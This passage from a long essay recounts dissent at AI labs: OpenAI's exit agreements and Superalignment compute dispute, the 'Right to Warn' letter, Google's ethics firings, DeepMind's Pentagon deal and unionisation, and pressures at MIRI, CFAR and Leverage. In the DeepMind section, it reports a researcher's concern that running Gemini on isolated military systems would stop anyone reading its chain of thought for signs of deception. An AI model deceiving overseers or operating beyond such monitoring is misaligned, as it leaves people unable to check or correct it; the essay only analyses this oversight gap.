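Kokotajlo refused to sign the release. Time valued the equity at stake at about $2 million, and he estimated that it was at least 85% of his family's net worth. If both figures are right, he expected to be left with at most about $350,000. He explained online that he wanted to be able to criticise the company later, although he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say and was a bit scared of media attention.

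Kelsey Piper revealed the agreement on 17 May 2024 in her Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*. A spokesperson told her that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. People close to the company thought this was a change of policy. When Piper asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

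Altman apologised the next day. He wrote that he was "genuinely embarrassed" and that he had not known about the provision but should have. Jason Kwon, by then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the company had noticed it about a month earlier.

On 22 May Piper published documents that made these apologies harder to accept. Kwon had signed a separation letter that told departing employees to sign a release within 60 days to keep their units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the secret agreement, in one case as recently as 29 April. Altman's signature was on the incorporation documents, dated 10 April 2023. Vox asked how the clauses could have got there without his knowledge, but OpenAI did not directly answer.

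Altman's signature doesn't prove that he read the clauses, since chief executives sign many long documents that lawyers draft. In 2025, twelve former employees asked a court to hear them in Musk's lawsuit, Fortune (2025) reported. One of them, Todor Markov, declared that Altman had lied to staff about how much he knew of the agreements. Markov was working for Anthropic by then, so he was not a disinterested witness. But even by Altman's account, he didn't notice for about five years that OpenAI had a provision for threatening former staff.

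### Whom OpenAI released, and from what

OpenAI announced that it would drop the clause from its standard paperwork, would never take away vested equity, and would release former employees from the promise not to criticise "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". Former employees would therefore remain bound if OpenAI had also agreed not to criticise them. Kokotajlo kept his units because of the promise on vested equity, so his refusal cost him far less than he had expected.

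Some people doubted that the release was real, because only five former employees had publicly confirmed it when the LessWrong post appeared. Piper replied in the comments that she was quite confident it was. About half a dozen former employees she had interviewed before the change had all since told her that they had been released, and many others had confirmed the same. These private confirmations are better evidence than the low public count, since most people don't want to announce their connection to a scandal. People who had left before 2019 did not reliably get an email but could get a release by asking.

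One former employee from OpenAI's nonprofit days stayed silent even after OpenAI's email released them from their promise not to criticise the company, because the email did not release them from their promise to keep the agreement secret. They could not explain that they had previously been barred from criticising OpenAI until they wrote to the human resources department and got permission.

| Restriction | What it prevented | Position after May 2024 |
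|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement, signed on joining | Disclosing what an employee had seen inside the company | Still in force |
| Non-disparagement clause | Criticism, even if it used only public facts | Lifted for most people, but not where the clause was mutual |
| Secrecy clause in the exit agreement | Revealing that the agreement existed | Some leavers had to ask for permission |
| Company control of tender offers | Selling equity without OpenAI's consent | Still in place, though OpenAI expected former staff to remain eligible |

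Piper believed that the exception for mutual agreements covered Sutskever and probably the leaders of Anthropic, who know as much as anyone about why Altman's colleagues stopped trusting him. If she is right about Dario Amodei, the clause has not stopped him from saying publicly that he left because of a lack of trust. Sutskever gave his account only under oath. Anthropic had also put non-disparagement clauses in some of its own severance agreements.

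### The end of the Superalignment team

On the day Piper's first story appeared, Jan Leike explained why he had resigned. He and Sutskever had led Superalignment, a team of about 25 people that OpenAI set up in July 2023 to find ways to control AI systems more intelligent than people. OpenAI said that such systems could lead to human extinction and that it had no solution for controlling them. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Researchers need compute, which is computing power mostly from specialised chips, to train AI models and run experiments on them.

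*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people who said the team got far less. The team's leaders also asked for extra chips between the quarterly budget rounds, and executives routinely turned them down. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it later put its share at 1% to 2% of the company's compute, and one researcher said most of that was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. OpenAI disputes this.

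The promise was difficult to judge partly because nobody had defined it. One of the people who spoke to Kahn said the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and nearly all of the rest in the fourth. The last reading would allow a share of roughly 1% or 2% in the first year, so a determined defender could say that OpenAI had not yet broken its word when it disbanded the team after ten months.

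This defence isn't very convincing, because a company that planned to deliver most of the compute later could have told the team so. Instead, when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. In August 2024 Altman restated the pledge as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts "across the entire company". That version is much easier to meet, because OpenAI decides which of its work counts as a safety effort.

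Five of Kahn's sources said the chip shortage grew worse after the board tried to remove Altman. Sutskever had voted for the removal and never returned to work, and without him nobody on the team had enough standing to win arguments about chips. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. If so, it can't have been a punishment for Sutskever's vote, but OpenAI looks no better, because it would have neglected its pledge even while the team's leader was still in favour.

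In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising machines smarter than they are. But the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Leike complained internally for about a year before he left, using what Hirschman calls voice before choosing exit. After the release of GPT-4 in 2023, he wrote to members of the board that "we are prioritizing the product and revenue above all else", with alignment and safety third, behind AI capabilities. In his first public message, he said only that he had resigned. On 17 May 2024, he added that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute.

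Altman replied that "he's right we have a lot more to do", according to The Blaze. OpenAI told the team's remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. This is a clear case of absorbed dissent, since the chief executive publicly agreed with the criticism and the company still disbanded the critic's team.

Altman and Brockman also defended a different approach to safety, with more testing of the models OpenAI was building and less reliance on theoretical methods for controlling future ones. The case for this is serious, because nobody can test a method of control on a system that doesn't exist. But it was an equally good reason not to make the pledge in July 2023, and it doesn't address Leike's complaint that products had taken priority over safety.

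Sutskever's farewell was much warmer than Leike's. He wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". Six months earlier he had accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. He may have changed his mind, a mutual agreement may have limited what he could say, or he may have wanted to leave politely. Outsiders could learn almost nothing from his farewell, as with the friendly announcement of Dario Amodei's departure in 2020.

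Speaking out did little harm to Leike's career. Anthropic hired him within two weeks to do similar work. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports, citing Kokotajlo, that by August 2024 nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of AI had left within several months. The proportion is approximate, because Kokotajlo was a critic counting from outside the company. Those who left were presumably some of the employees most worried about the danger, and if so, the remaining staff would have been less worried on average.

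### Two dismissals for alleged leaking

In April 2024, a month before the Superalignment team ended, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of that team, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on AI reasoning and had also spent time on safety. The company alleged that they had leaked information.

Aschenbrenner gave his side in a podcast interview in June. He had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most valuable secrets. After what he called a major security incident, he sent the memo to members of the board, and managers reprimanded him for it. He said the alleged leak was a document about safety and security planning that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive. Colleagues commonly shared work this way, he said. Zvi Mowshowitz summarised the interview in *OpenAI #8* (2024).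 He also highlighted that Aschenbrenner had refused to sign the letter demanding Altman's return, and that, by Aschenbrenner's account, OpenAI had told him explicitly that it would not have fired him without the memo.

An OpenAI spokeswoman told the New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised in the memo "did not lead to his separation", and that the company disagreed with his description of its security. In the same article, the newspaper revealed that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messages in early 2023 and stolen details about the design of its technology. OpenAI had told its staff and board but not the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The company said it had dealt with the incident before Aschenbrenner joined.

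Nobody outside OpenAI can settle the dispute without seeing the shared document and the company's record of the dismissal. Both sides agree that Aschenbrenner shared a document with outsiders and that he complained to the board. A manager already angry about the memo could have used a minor breach of confidentiality to dismiss him, and might not have recorded that motive.

If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, his case is more worrying than the exit agreements, because he took a security problem to the board rather than the press. Punishing employees for this discourages them from using the one channel that keeps a company's secrets inside. Much less is known about Izmailov's case, and there is no good reason to assume it resembled Aschenbrenner's.

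### "A Right to Warn"

On 4 June 2024 thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter to AI companies. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names, including Kokotajlo, Hilton and William Saunders, who had worked on the Superalignment team. The other six stayed anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

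The signatories argued that ordinary protection for whistleblowers is not enough, because it mostly covers illegal conduct and many of the risks of AI are not yet subject to any regulation. They asked companies to accept four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and will not retaliate against critics by interfering with their vested equity.
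2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise such concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism, and let staff take their concerns to the public as well as to those bodies, so long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly disclose confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

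OpenAI had largely conceded the first principle two weeks earlier, at least on paper. The fourth goes much further. It would let an employee publish the result of an internal safety test, for example, if the board and regulators had ignored it. A company could reasonably object that the employee would decide when the other processes had failed, and that an employee who was wrong might expose information useful to criminals or competitors. The signatories partly met this objection by agreeing that staff should first use an anonymous internal process, once an adequate one existed. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record. It already had an anonymous hotline, but someone who distrusts the company's leaders would take little comfort in a hotline the company runs.

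In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what American companies tell investors, to investigate OpenAI's agreements with its staff. They said the agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up any SEC whistleblower rewards. Federal rules forbid companies from obstructing anyone who wants to report a possible violation to the SEC. A safety problem can fall under the SEC's authority if, for instance, a company has misled its investors about it.

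OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make such reports and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. The SEC declined to comment. There is no public record of a penalty against OpenAI over the agreements. It is unclear whether the SEC opened an inquiry, because it usually keeps inquiries confidential.

### Did the agreements hide safety information?

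If the exit agreements had been hiding alarming facts, some should have come out once OpenAI released its former staff, but at first hardly any did. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) observed that anyone hoping for "jaw-dropping allegations" from the signatories would probably be disappointed. In the press coverage of the letter, Kokotajlo made one specific complaint, about Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India, which Microsoft denied. Later accounts support Kokotajlo, including one from Hilton, who worked at OpenAI at the time and said the required safety review "just was kind of completely ignored".

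Kokotajlo's case is the most useful one for separating the effects of the two kinds of contract. He never signed the exit agreement, so he was free to criticise OpenAI from the day he left, but he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining. His public statements were mostly judgments, such as his view that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to be first to build AGI, and contained very little internal detail. The confidentiality agreement may have prevented him from disclosing facts, or he may have known few alarming ones, and we can't tell which from a single case.

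The former employee who later worked at METR reached a similar view from experience. They thought confidentiality agreements deterred people from criticising labs over safety more than non-disparagement clauses did. They added that labs also had informal power over critics, since they could show less enthusiasm for joint research or make life harder for critics' friends who still worked there. Many researchers also want outsiders to see them as neutral experts, not campaigners.

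Still, the threat to equity kept some people from speaking openly. Kahn's sources on the missing compute withheld their names because they feared for their jobs, their vested equity or both. Their information became public ten months after the pledge, but their anonymity made it easier for OpenAI to ignore, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

Saunders is the clearest example of someone who said more over time. He resigned in February 2024, and when people asked him why, he answered "no comment". By the summer he had signed the letter and published an essay about his three years at OpenAI, in which he described imagining himself as a nuclear physicist. In September he told a Senate subcommittee that for long periods OpenAI's security had been so weak that he or hundreds of other engineers could have stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. His testimony was specific and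 he had been in a position to know, so it made Aschenbrenner's memo look a good deal more reasonable. The Senate's invitation helped Saunders to speak, and the end of the non-disparagement clause may have helped too.

The agreements probably did more harm by hiding how many people had doubts. In November 2023, an OpenAI employee deciding whether to sign the letter for Altman's return could have asked what former colleagues thought of him, but most of them had strong financial reasons not to answer in public. Writers on LessWrong also worried about former employees who had moved into public roles, including the head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute and the chief technology officer of its British counterpart. They did not know whether either had signed. Hilton replied that such jobs don't usually involve publicly criticising a company, and Piper guessed that OpenAI had released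 any of these former employees who had been bound. Both may well be right, but a government that relies on a former employee to assess a lab should know about any contract that could affect the assessment.

In 2024, OpenAI kept private most of what outsiders would need to judge its models, including the full results of its safety tests and its reasons for releasing particular models. Little had changed two years later, when Nolan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

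The former METR employee wanted labs to protect staff who report safety concerns, even when their reports disclose confidential information. They also liked a more modest idea: a lab would mark certain public promises, and employees could anonymously attach public corrections to them. If OpenAI had done this with its pledge to the Superalignment team, an employee could have added in autumn 2023 that the team had not received the chips.

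## Google and Google DeepMind: ethics researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and military contracts

Google's parent company employs more than 180,000 people and has never asked most of them, such as engineers who work on maps or advertising, to believe that AI could save or destroy humanity. But several of Google's AI researchers have lost or left their jobs because of their views about what the company was doing with AI.

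### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

Gebru and Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team, which studied the social harms of the company's technology, so criticism was part of their job. In autumn 2020 they wrote a paper with the linguist Emily Bender and others about large language models, which Google was already using in its search engine. The paper appeared in March 2021 as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*.

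"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", by Bender, Gebru and their co-authors, argued that developers were making language models ever bigger without weighing the harms. Training uses a lot of energy, and the people most exposed to climate change rarely benefit from the models. The training text comes mostly from the internet, so it over-represents people who write a lot online, and it contains more racist and sexist language than anyone could check. The title compares the models to parrots because they learn which words tend to follow which, without reference to meaning. Their output is still fluent, so readers assume that somebody meant it. The paper recommended smaller, carefully documented datasets.

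In November 2020 Megan Kacholia, a Google vice president, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. Gebru offered to remove her own name if Google told her who had reviewed the paper and agreed on a clearer process for future ones. She wrote that otherwise she would work out a date to leave. She also emailed an internal group for women and their allies, urging members to stop writing documents about diversity, which she said made no difference.

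On 2 December Google told Gebru that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, because parts of that email were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Gebru said she had not resigned and Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, maintained that she had resigned. Gebru had only proposed to discuss a leaving date. Google chose one for her and gave her conduct as the reason, which is much closer to a dismissal than to a resignation.

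Dean told staff that the paper had reached internal review a day before its deadline, although Google required two weeks, and that it ignored relevant research, including work on more efficient models. Colleagues answered that Google often approved papers at short notice. Dean had a point about the research. The paper cited an estimate that one training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and in April 2021 David Patterson, Dean and colleagues calculated that this was 88 times too high. Such an error usually calls for a correction, but Google had asked for the paper to be withdrawn.

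More than 2,600 Google employees signed a protest letter. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised that the episode had led some staff to question their place at Google, but did not say the company was wrong to end Gebru's employment.

Mitchell used a script to search her work messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google locked her out of her account in January 2021 and dismissed her on 19 February. It alleged that she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing. Both accounts may be true, since an employee can easily break security rules while gathering evidence against her employer.

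Gebru later founded her own research institute, and Mitchell joined the AI company Hugging Face. The dispute brought their paper far more readers than it would otherwise have had. The paper relied on published research, so it gave outsiders no new facts about Google's models, and they learned more from the press coverage. Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on "sensitive topics" and had asked authors in at least three cases not to cast its technology in a negative light. This gave people who relied on Google's research to judge its products a reason to be more careful.

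### Geoffrey Hinton leaves on good terms

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, had worked part-time at Google since it bought his small company in 2013. He left in spring 2023, aged 75. He no longer believed, as he once had, that machines more intelligent than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, and he thought nobody knew how to control them.

When the New York Times reported his resignation on 1 May, Hinton objected to its suggestion that he had quit in order to criticise Google. He wrote on Twitter that he had left so that he could discuss the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and that Google had "acted very responsibly". But he had told the newspaper that Google was careful about what it released until Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, and that he feared the two companies were now in a race that might be impossible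 to stop.

Google does not seem to have pushed Hinton out. In a 2025 interview on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, he said that the company had encouraged him to stay and work on AI safety, and that he had wanted to retire anyway. But he thought that people who work for a big company censor themselves because it feels wrong to damage their employer, even when they could get away with it. Better contracts would not prevent this kind of self-censorship.

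Hinton lost very little by leaving Google, because he was a celebrated scientist at the end of his career and had praised the company. When CNN asked him about Gebru and her colleagues, he said their concerns were not "as existentially serious" as his own. Meredith Whittaker, who had helped organise protests at Google before she left in 2019, criticised him for failing to support Gebru when it might have mattered. Hinton disclosed no incident or test result. He lent his authority to the public debate, which he felt able to do only as a former employee.

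### DeepMind's promises on military use

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI lab, in 2014 and merged it with its other main AI research group in 2023. Before the sale, DeepMind's founders already wanted to build AGI for the benefit of humanity, and they tried to keep militaries from using it. Alex Turner, a research scientist who left DeepMind in June 2026, describes the promises that followed in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*.

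| Year | Promise | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | DeepMind's founders sell to Google on terms that rule out using its technology "for military or intelligence purposes" | Google supplies Gemini, the model DeepMind builds, for the Pentagon's classified work |
| 2018 | DeepMind, its founders and Jeff Dean pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons | Critics say that Google's Pentagon contract breaks the pledge |
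| 2018 | Google promises not to design AI for weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, or for surveillance that violates international norms | Google removed both promises in February 2025 |

Google made the last promise because its staff forced it to. In 2018 it was helping the Pentagon use AI to analyse drone footage under Project Maven. Thousands of employees signed a petition, several resigned, and Google let the contract lapse (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

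In May 2024, nearly 200 DeepMind staff, about 5% of the lab, signed an internal letter. TIME's *Workers at Google DeepMind Push Company to Drop AI Military Contracts* (2024) made it public that August. The signatories were worried about reports that Google sold AI and cloud computing to the Israeli military, although they wrote that their concerns were not "about the geopolitics of any particular conflict", according to The Verge Today's *Google DeepMind staff call for end to military contracts*. They asked the leaders to investigate whether armies and arms makers were using Google's cloud services, cut off any military access to DeepMind's technology, and set up a body to prevent such uses in future.

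Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, answered at a staff meeting in June that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that Google's terms of service bound its cloud customers. Signatories told TIME that they had received no meaningful response.

Eight months after that meeting, Google deleted the written rule behind the first part of her answer. In a post announcing the change, Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, and another executive argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. Hassabis later said that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner replied that this could not be true, since Hassabis had announced the changes himself. Under the new principles, Google judges whether the likely benefits of a project substantially outweigh the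 risks. Anyone could have checked a military contract against the old rule, but staff can't easily show that managers have broken the new one.

### One researcher tries to stop the Pentagon deal

Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded that AI companies let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the government labelled it a "supply chain risk", which threatened its sales to other customers. Turner spent months trying to make Google refuse too, and described this in detail in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026).

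Turner assumed that Google would not care if a hundred ordinary engineers quit, but would care about losing a few people it couldn't replace. He also thought a large group of such people could easily break up, because Pichai could offer the most senior ones $15 million each to stay, and the rest, unsure who was still committed, would give up. So Turner concentrated on Dean, who had signed the 2018 pledge and was by then Google's chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project.

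Turner posted his objections in an internal discussion channel, and more than 125 colleagues reacted to one message with a heart, which let the quieter ones show agreement at almost no risk. He believed that Google disapproved of open organising in large channels, so he noted who had reacted and wrote to them privately. About 250 employees soon signed a petition to Dean.

Dean and other Google researchers signed a brief supporting Anthropic in court. The New York Times reported that this made some officials warier of relying on Google, so the campaign may have delayed the deal. But Dean did not take up Turner's suggestion that he lead a new body to review sensitive contracts. Under the 25 pages of rules Turner drafted, the body could delay a contract by up to ten days. Google's leaders could overrule it, but they would have to disclose this to AI staff in a yearly report. Turner sent the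 draft to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Turner spoke to some of their junior colleagues but never got an answer from the two senior staff.

Google signed the deal on 27 April 2026, hours after more than 600 employees publicly asked Pichai not to, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. The company did not announce it to staff, and Turner found out from a group chat at 11.45 that night.

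In the contract, Google states that its AI "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording doesn't create an enforceable duty for the Pentagon. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, said that Google must also remove technical safeguards that stop the government from doing something lawful. He thought the terms were more permissive than those OpenAI had accepted.

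In Google's defense, OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, and Anthropic's treatment showed what could happen to a company that refused. Google had also stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review, and Turner gave it credit for that. Hassabis had once tried to put DeepMind under a semi-independent board, but Pichai refused. Hassabis concluded that he could do more good by earning trust and having a seat "at the table" when a safety question came up. Turner argued that the Pentagon contract was such a question, and that Hassabis had not secured a single binding term. That is hard to rebut from public evidence, although nobody outside Google knows what the company might have signed without him.

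Turner also described a safety problem that would arise even if the Pentagon never built an autonomous weapon. Developers look for signs of deception by reading a model's chain of thought, the rough reasoning it writes out before it answers. He expected the Pentagon to run Gemini on isolated computers, where Google could not read this reasoning and the military would have no staff trained to do so. He inferred this from public documents and admitted that part of it was a guess. In the essay he gave an unusually full account of how Google had handled a dissenter, but he disclosed no unpublished test results and withheld most of the petition and everything Dean had said to him over lunch. He never spoke to reporters during his campaign.

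### Resignations, a union and another lifetime clause

Turner turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and left on 9 June without another job. By then he knew of one other person leaving over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on the security of Google's Android phones. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reported Mayrhofer's resignation. Google staff also signed the July 2026 letter asking for a way to slow AI development.

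More prominent figures left their posts in August, but there is little reason to think they had stopped believing in the mission. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chairman, and wrote that he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Dean and several other prominent researchers left at the same time. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, linked the upheaval to DeepMind's commercial troubles. Turner added a note to his essay that praised Dean for honouring the pledge but acknowledged that no public information showed Dean had left because of the Pentagon.

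The same month, Google moved its 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to its global affairs department. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* describes worries that the team would lose its independence and its access to the researchers building the models.

Sofia Liguori resigned from DeepMind on 20 October in open protest. She had joined in 2023 and worked on sending power through electricity grids more efficiently. While on maternity leave she learned more about Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to Israel's government. Google says the work is not directed at sensitive military uses. When she returned in August 2025, she wrote to her team asking to discuss Nimbus at a meeting, and a senior manager refused. She told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its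 Role in Gaza*, that she then posted news articles in internal channels and that those containing the word "genocide" were removed for "aggressive language".

Liguori stopped working the day after Google's Pentagon deal became public, using up sick leave and holiday until she resigned. By then her doubts went well beyond the contracts, and she no longer believed DeepMind's central claim that its technology would benefit humanity. She told colleagues that racing to deploy AI agents in present-day society "will definitely be a net evil" (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

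She had always been ready for Google to fire her, but she was more afraid that it would sue her. Her contract contained a lifelong non-disparagement clause. Google's staff accepted the clause when they joined, so they couldn't refuse it when they left, as people leaving OpenAI could. In early November, DeepMind researchers protested that the clause could silence warnings about AI risks, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026).

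A Google executive then told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving. Google has also changed its contracts for new recruits, but researchers still want it to amend the old ones, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). They have good reason to, because a company can go back on a promise not to enforce a clause more easily than it can restore a deleted one, and a cautious person deciding whether to speak will probably read the contract rather than the announcement.

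In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that about 300 people in DeepMind's London office were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union. A year later, as news of the Pentagon negotiations spread, staff voted to unionise, and on 5 May 2026 they asked Google to recognise the Communication Workers Union and Unite. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, noted that this would be the first union at a frontier lab. The Communication Workers Union said its members wanted to stop Israel and the US military from using Google's AI, according to AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026). The Verge Today reported that they also wanted a right to abstain from projects that violated their "personal moral or ethical standards", and that they were considering "research strikes", in which they would stop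 improving products such as Gemini.

Several meetings with management produced no agreement. A union officer complained that Google had treated the request as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while Google said it had acted in good faith and listened to staff on both sides. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British government body that settles disputes over union recognition, for a formal ballot whose result would bind the company. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reported that about 1,000 staff were eligible. Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) reported that by 1 December organisers were preparing for a vote among 1,200.

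### Easier to live with, and easier to ignore

Google's staff have mostly been able to express doubts about the company's work without losing their jobs. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, said publicly that he was "incredibly ashamed" of the Pentagon deal, and he was still at the company when Turner's essay came out. Turner messaged the chief executive uninvited and reports no punishment. He knew of only two resignations, compared with the 600 signatures. A researcher who joined to study proteins or power grids can tell herself that another department signed the contract, but that argument would be harder to make at a lab with a single mission. Liguori eventually stopped believing that argument and called her own project "building the nice face of the devil".

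Google's managers have tolerated staff who say a decision is wrong, but have been much harder on those who try to disrupt the business or contest management's right to decide. Google ended Gebru's employment after she set conditions for staying and criticised the company to colleagues. In April 2024 it dismissed dozens of employees over sit-in protests against Project Nimbus.

Tolerating critics does Google little harm because they are a small part of a large workforce. The 600 signatories of April 2026 were about one in every 300 employees. The OpenAI board, by contrast, gave way in 2023 because nearly the whole staff had threatened to leave. One reader of Turner's essay, who worked at Google from 2013 to 2017, remembered the company as a "BIG moral maze", meaning a bureaucracy in which people get ahead by pleasing their superiors rather than following their consciences.

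Size can't be the whole explanation, because Google was already very large in 2018, when its staff stopped Project Maven. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that Google learned from that defeat and closed the internal social network and many of the mailing lists that employees had used to organise. Layoffs have also made tech workers less secure. In the same Fortune article, an anonymous researcher said that in 2026 some DeepMind staff had not heard of the Pentagon contract or the letter against it.

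A union would give these scattered critics a permanent way to find one another and some protection, but no say over Google's customers. When the Central Arbitration Committee orders a company to recognise a union, British law only requires the two sides to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, unless they agree to cover more. Even if DeepMind's staff won their ballot, they would still need Google's consent before they could refuse to work on a weapon.

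## MIRI, CFAR and Leverage Research: former members describe the pressure to believe

In the 2010s, people at a few small nonprofits around Berkeley, California, often worked with their friends and housemates, and sometimes with their informal therapists. If they stopped believing in the mission, they could be much less sure of keeping their friends and homes than a Google engineer who loses faith in the company's AI work.

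In October 2021, two former members described what it was like to have doubts at these organisations. Zoe Curzi published an essay about Leverage Research, where she had worked from 2017 to 2019. Days later, Jessica Taylor (2021), in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, wrote that most of what people thought bad about Leverage had also happened around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where she had worked until 2017, and its sister organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). Taylor had said little in public since leaving, largely out of fear. She found it easier to write after Curzi had done so and readers had reacted well, as the threshold model would predict.

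### Three organisations and one social circle

MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's nonprofit, did mathematical research on how to prevent machines that are smarter than people from causing a catastrophe. It never had more than a few dozen staff. CFAR, which was even smaller, ran workshops on clearer thinking, along with some programmes meant to steer promising people towards MIRI. In *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research*, a LessWrong discussion, a former CFAR employee listed nine people who worked there in October 2018, three of them part-time. Many staff at MIRI and CFAR belonged to the "rationalist" community that had grown up around LessWrong.

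Leverage recruited from the same community as AI safety organisations and competed with them for some donors, but it was not one itself. It had considered working on AGI and decided this was too risky. Leverage Research (2023) put its peak size at 45 people and the cost of its nonprofit work from 2011 to mid-2019 at $3.8 million. Its founder, Geoff Anders, and his colleagues hoped that studying the mind would make them better at studying it, and that the gains would compound until they could take on almost any of the world's problems. In the early years they lived and worked in shared houses.

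Leverage looked for recruits who would stay through large changes in their worldview and despite outside opposition. These criteria select for loyalty in Hirschman's sense. Leverage also helped run a summer fellowship for the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2016 and hired four of its 18 fellows. Some fellows learned that Leverage was involved only when they arrived at the house where they would live, according to a participant who commented on *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, another LessWrong post.

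### What Curzi described

In passages from an essay that Taylor quotes, Curzi writes that a supervisor said in private that Anders was probably the best philosopher who had ever lived. As Curzi understood it, the plan for saving the world needed a team of "highly moldable young people" to turn themselves into Elon Musks. To that end, staff "debugged" one another, which meant searching for the beliefs and habits that held a person back. Trainers debugged people they lived with or whose funding they decided. Debugging mostly went down the hierarchy, and juniors never debugged their superiors.

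Under this arrangement, a junior who doubted the plan could easily end up discussing her own faults instead of the plan's. Curzi wrote that Leverage was very good at convincing her that she was wrong and that her feelings didn't matter. She wrote that it took her years to trust herself again.

In 2018 Leverage began what it called intention research, in which staff paid very close attention to one another's non-verbal signals. Some came to believe they were affecting each other's minds without meaning to, and a few feared colleagues had planted something like a demon in them. Conflict grew, some researchers seemed to be suffering, and Anders closed the project in June 2019 with a month's notice.

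Curzi directly witnessed what her supervisors said and her own distress. She inferred, reasonably, that Leverage caused the distress. Her account of the organisation's aims is harder to assess. In her account, one supervisor regularly talked about taking over the US government as a daunting but inevitable step, but a former employee denied on LessWrong that this was ever the project's stated purpose. Both could be right, since a supervisor can say things in private that the organisation would never state.

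### Leverage's apology and its inquiry

Anders replied to Curzi within days. He apologised, blamed arrogance, "especially my arrogance", and called her essay "basically honest". Leverage offered to pay for therapy that former staff had needed, named intermediaries for people who didn't want to contact it directly, and held an inquiry. The inquiry concluded that most of the roughly 45 people had positive experiences and that three to five had very negative ones. It also identified seven mistakes, among them a disdain for conventional wisdom and too much reliance on psychological solutions.

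Three to five people out of 45 is between 7% and 11%. The investigators acknowledged that not everyone had agreed to speak to them, "including those who may have had the worst experiences", so the true figure may well be higher. An average over the whole staff is also a poor guide to the experience of the psychology researchers of 2018 and 2019, who were the most exposed.

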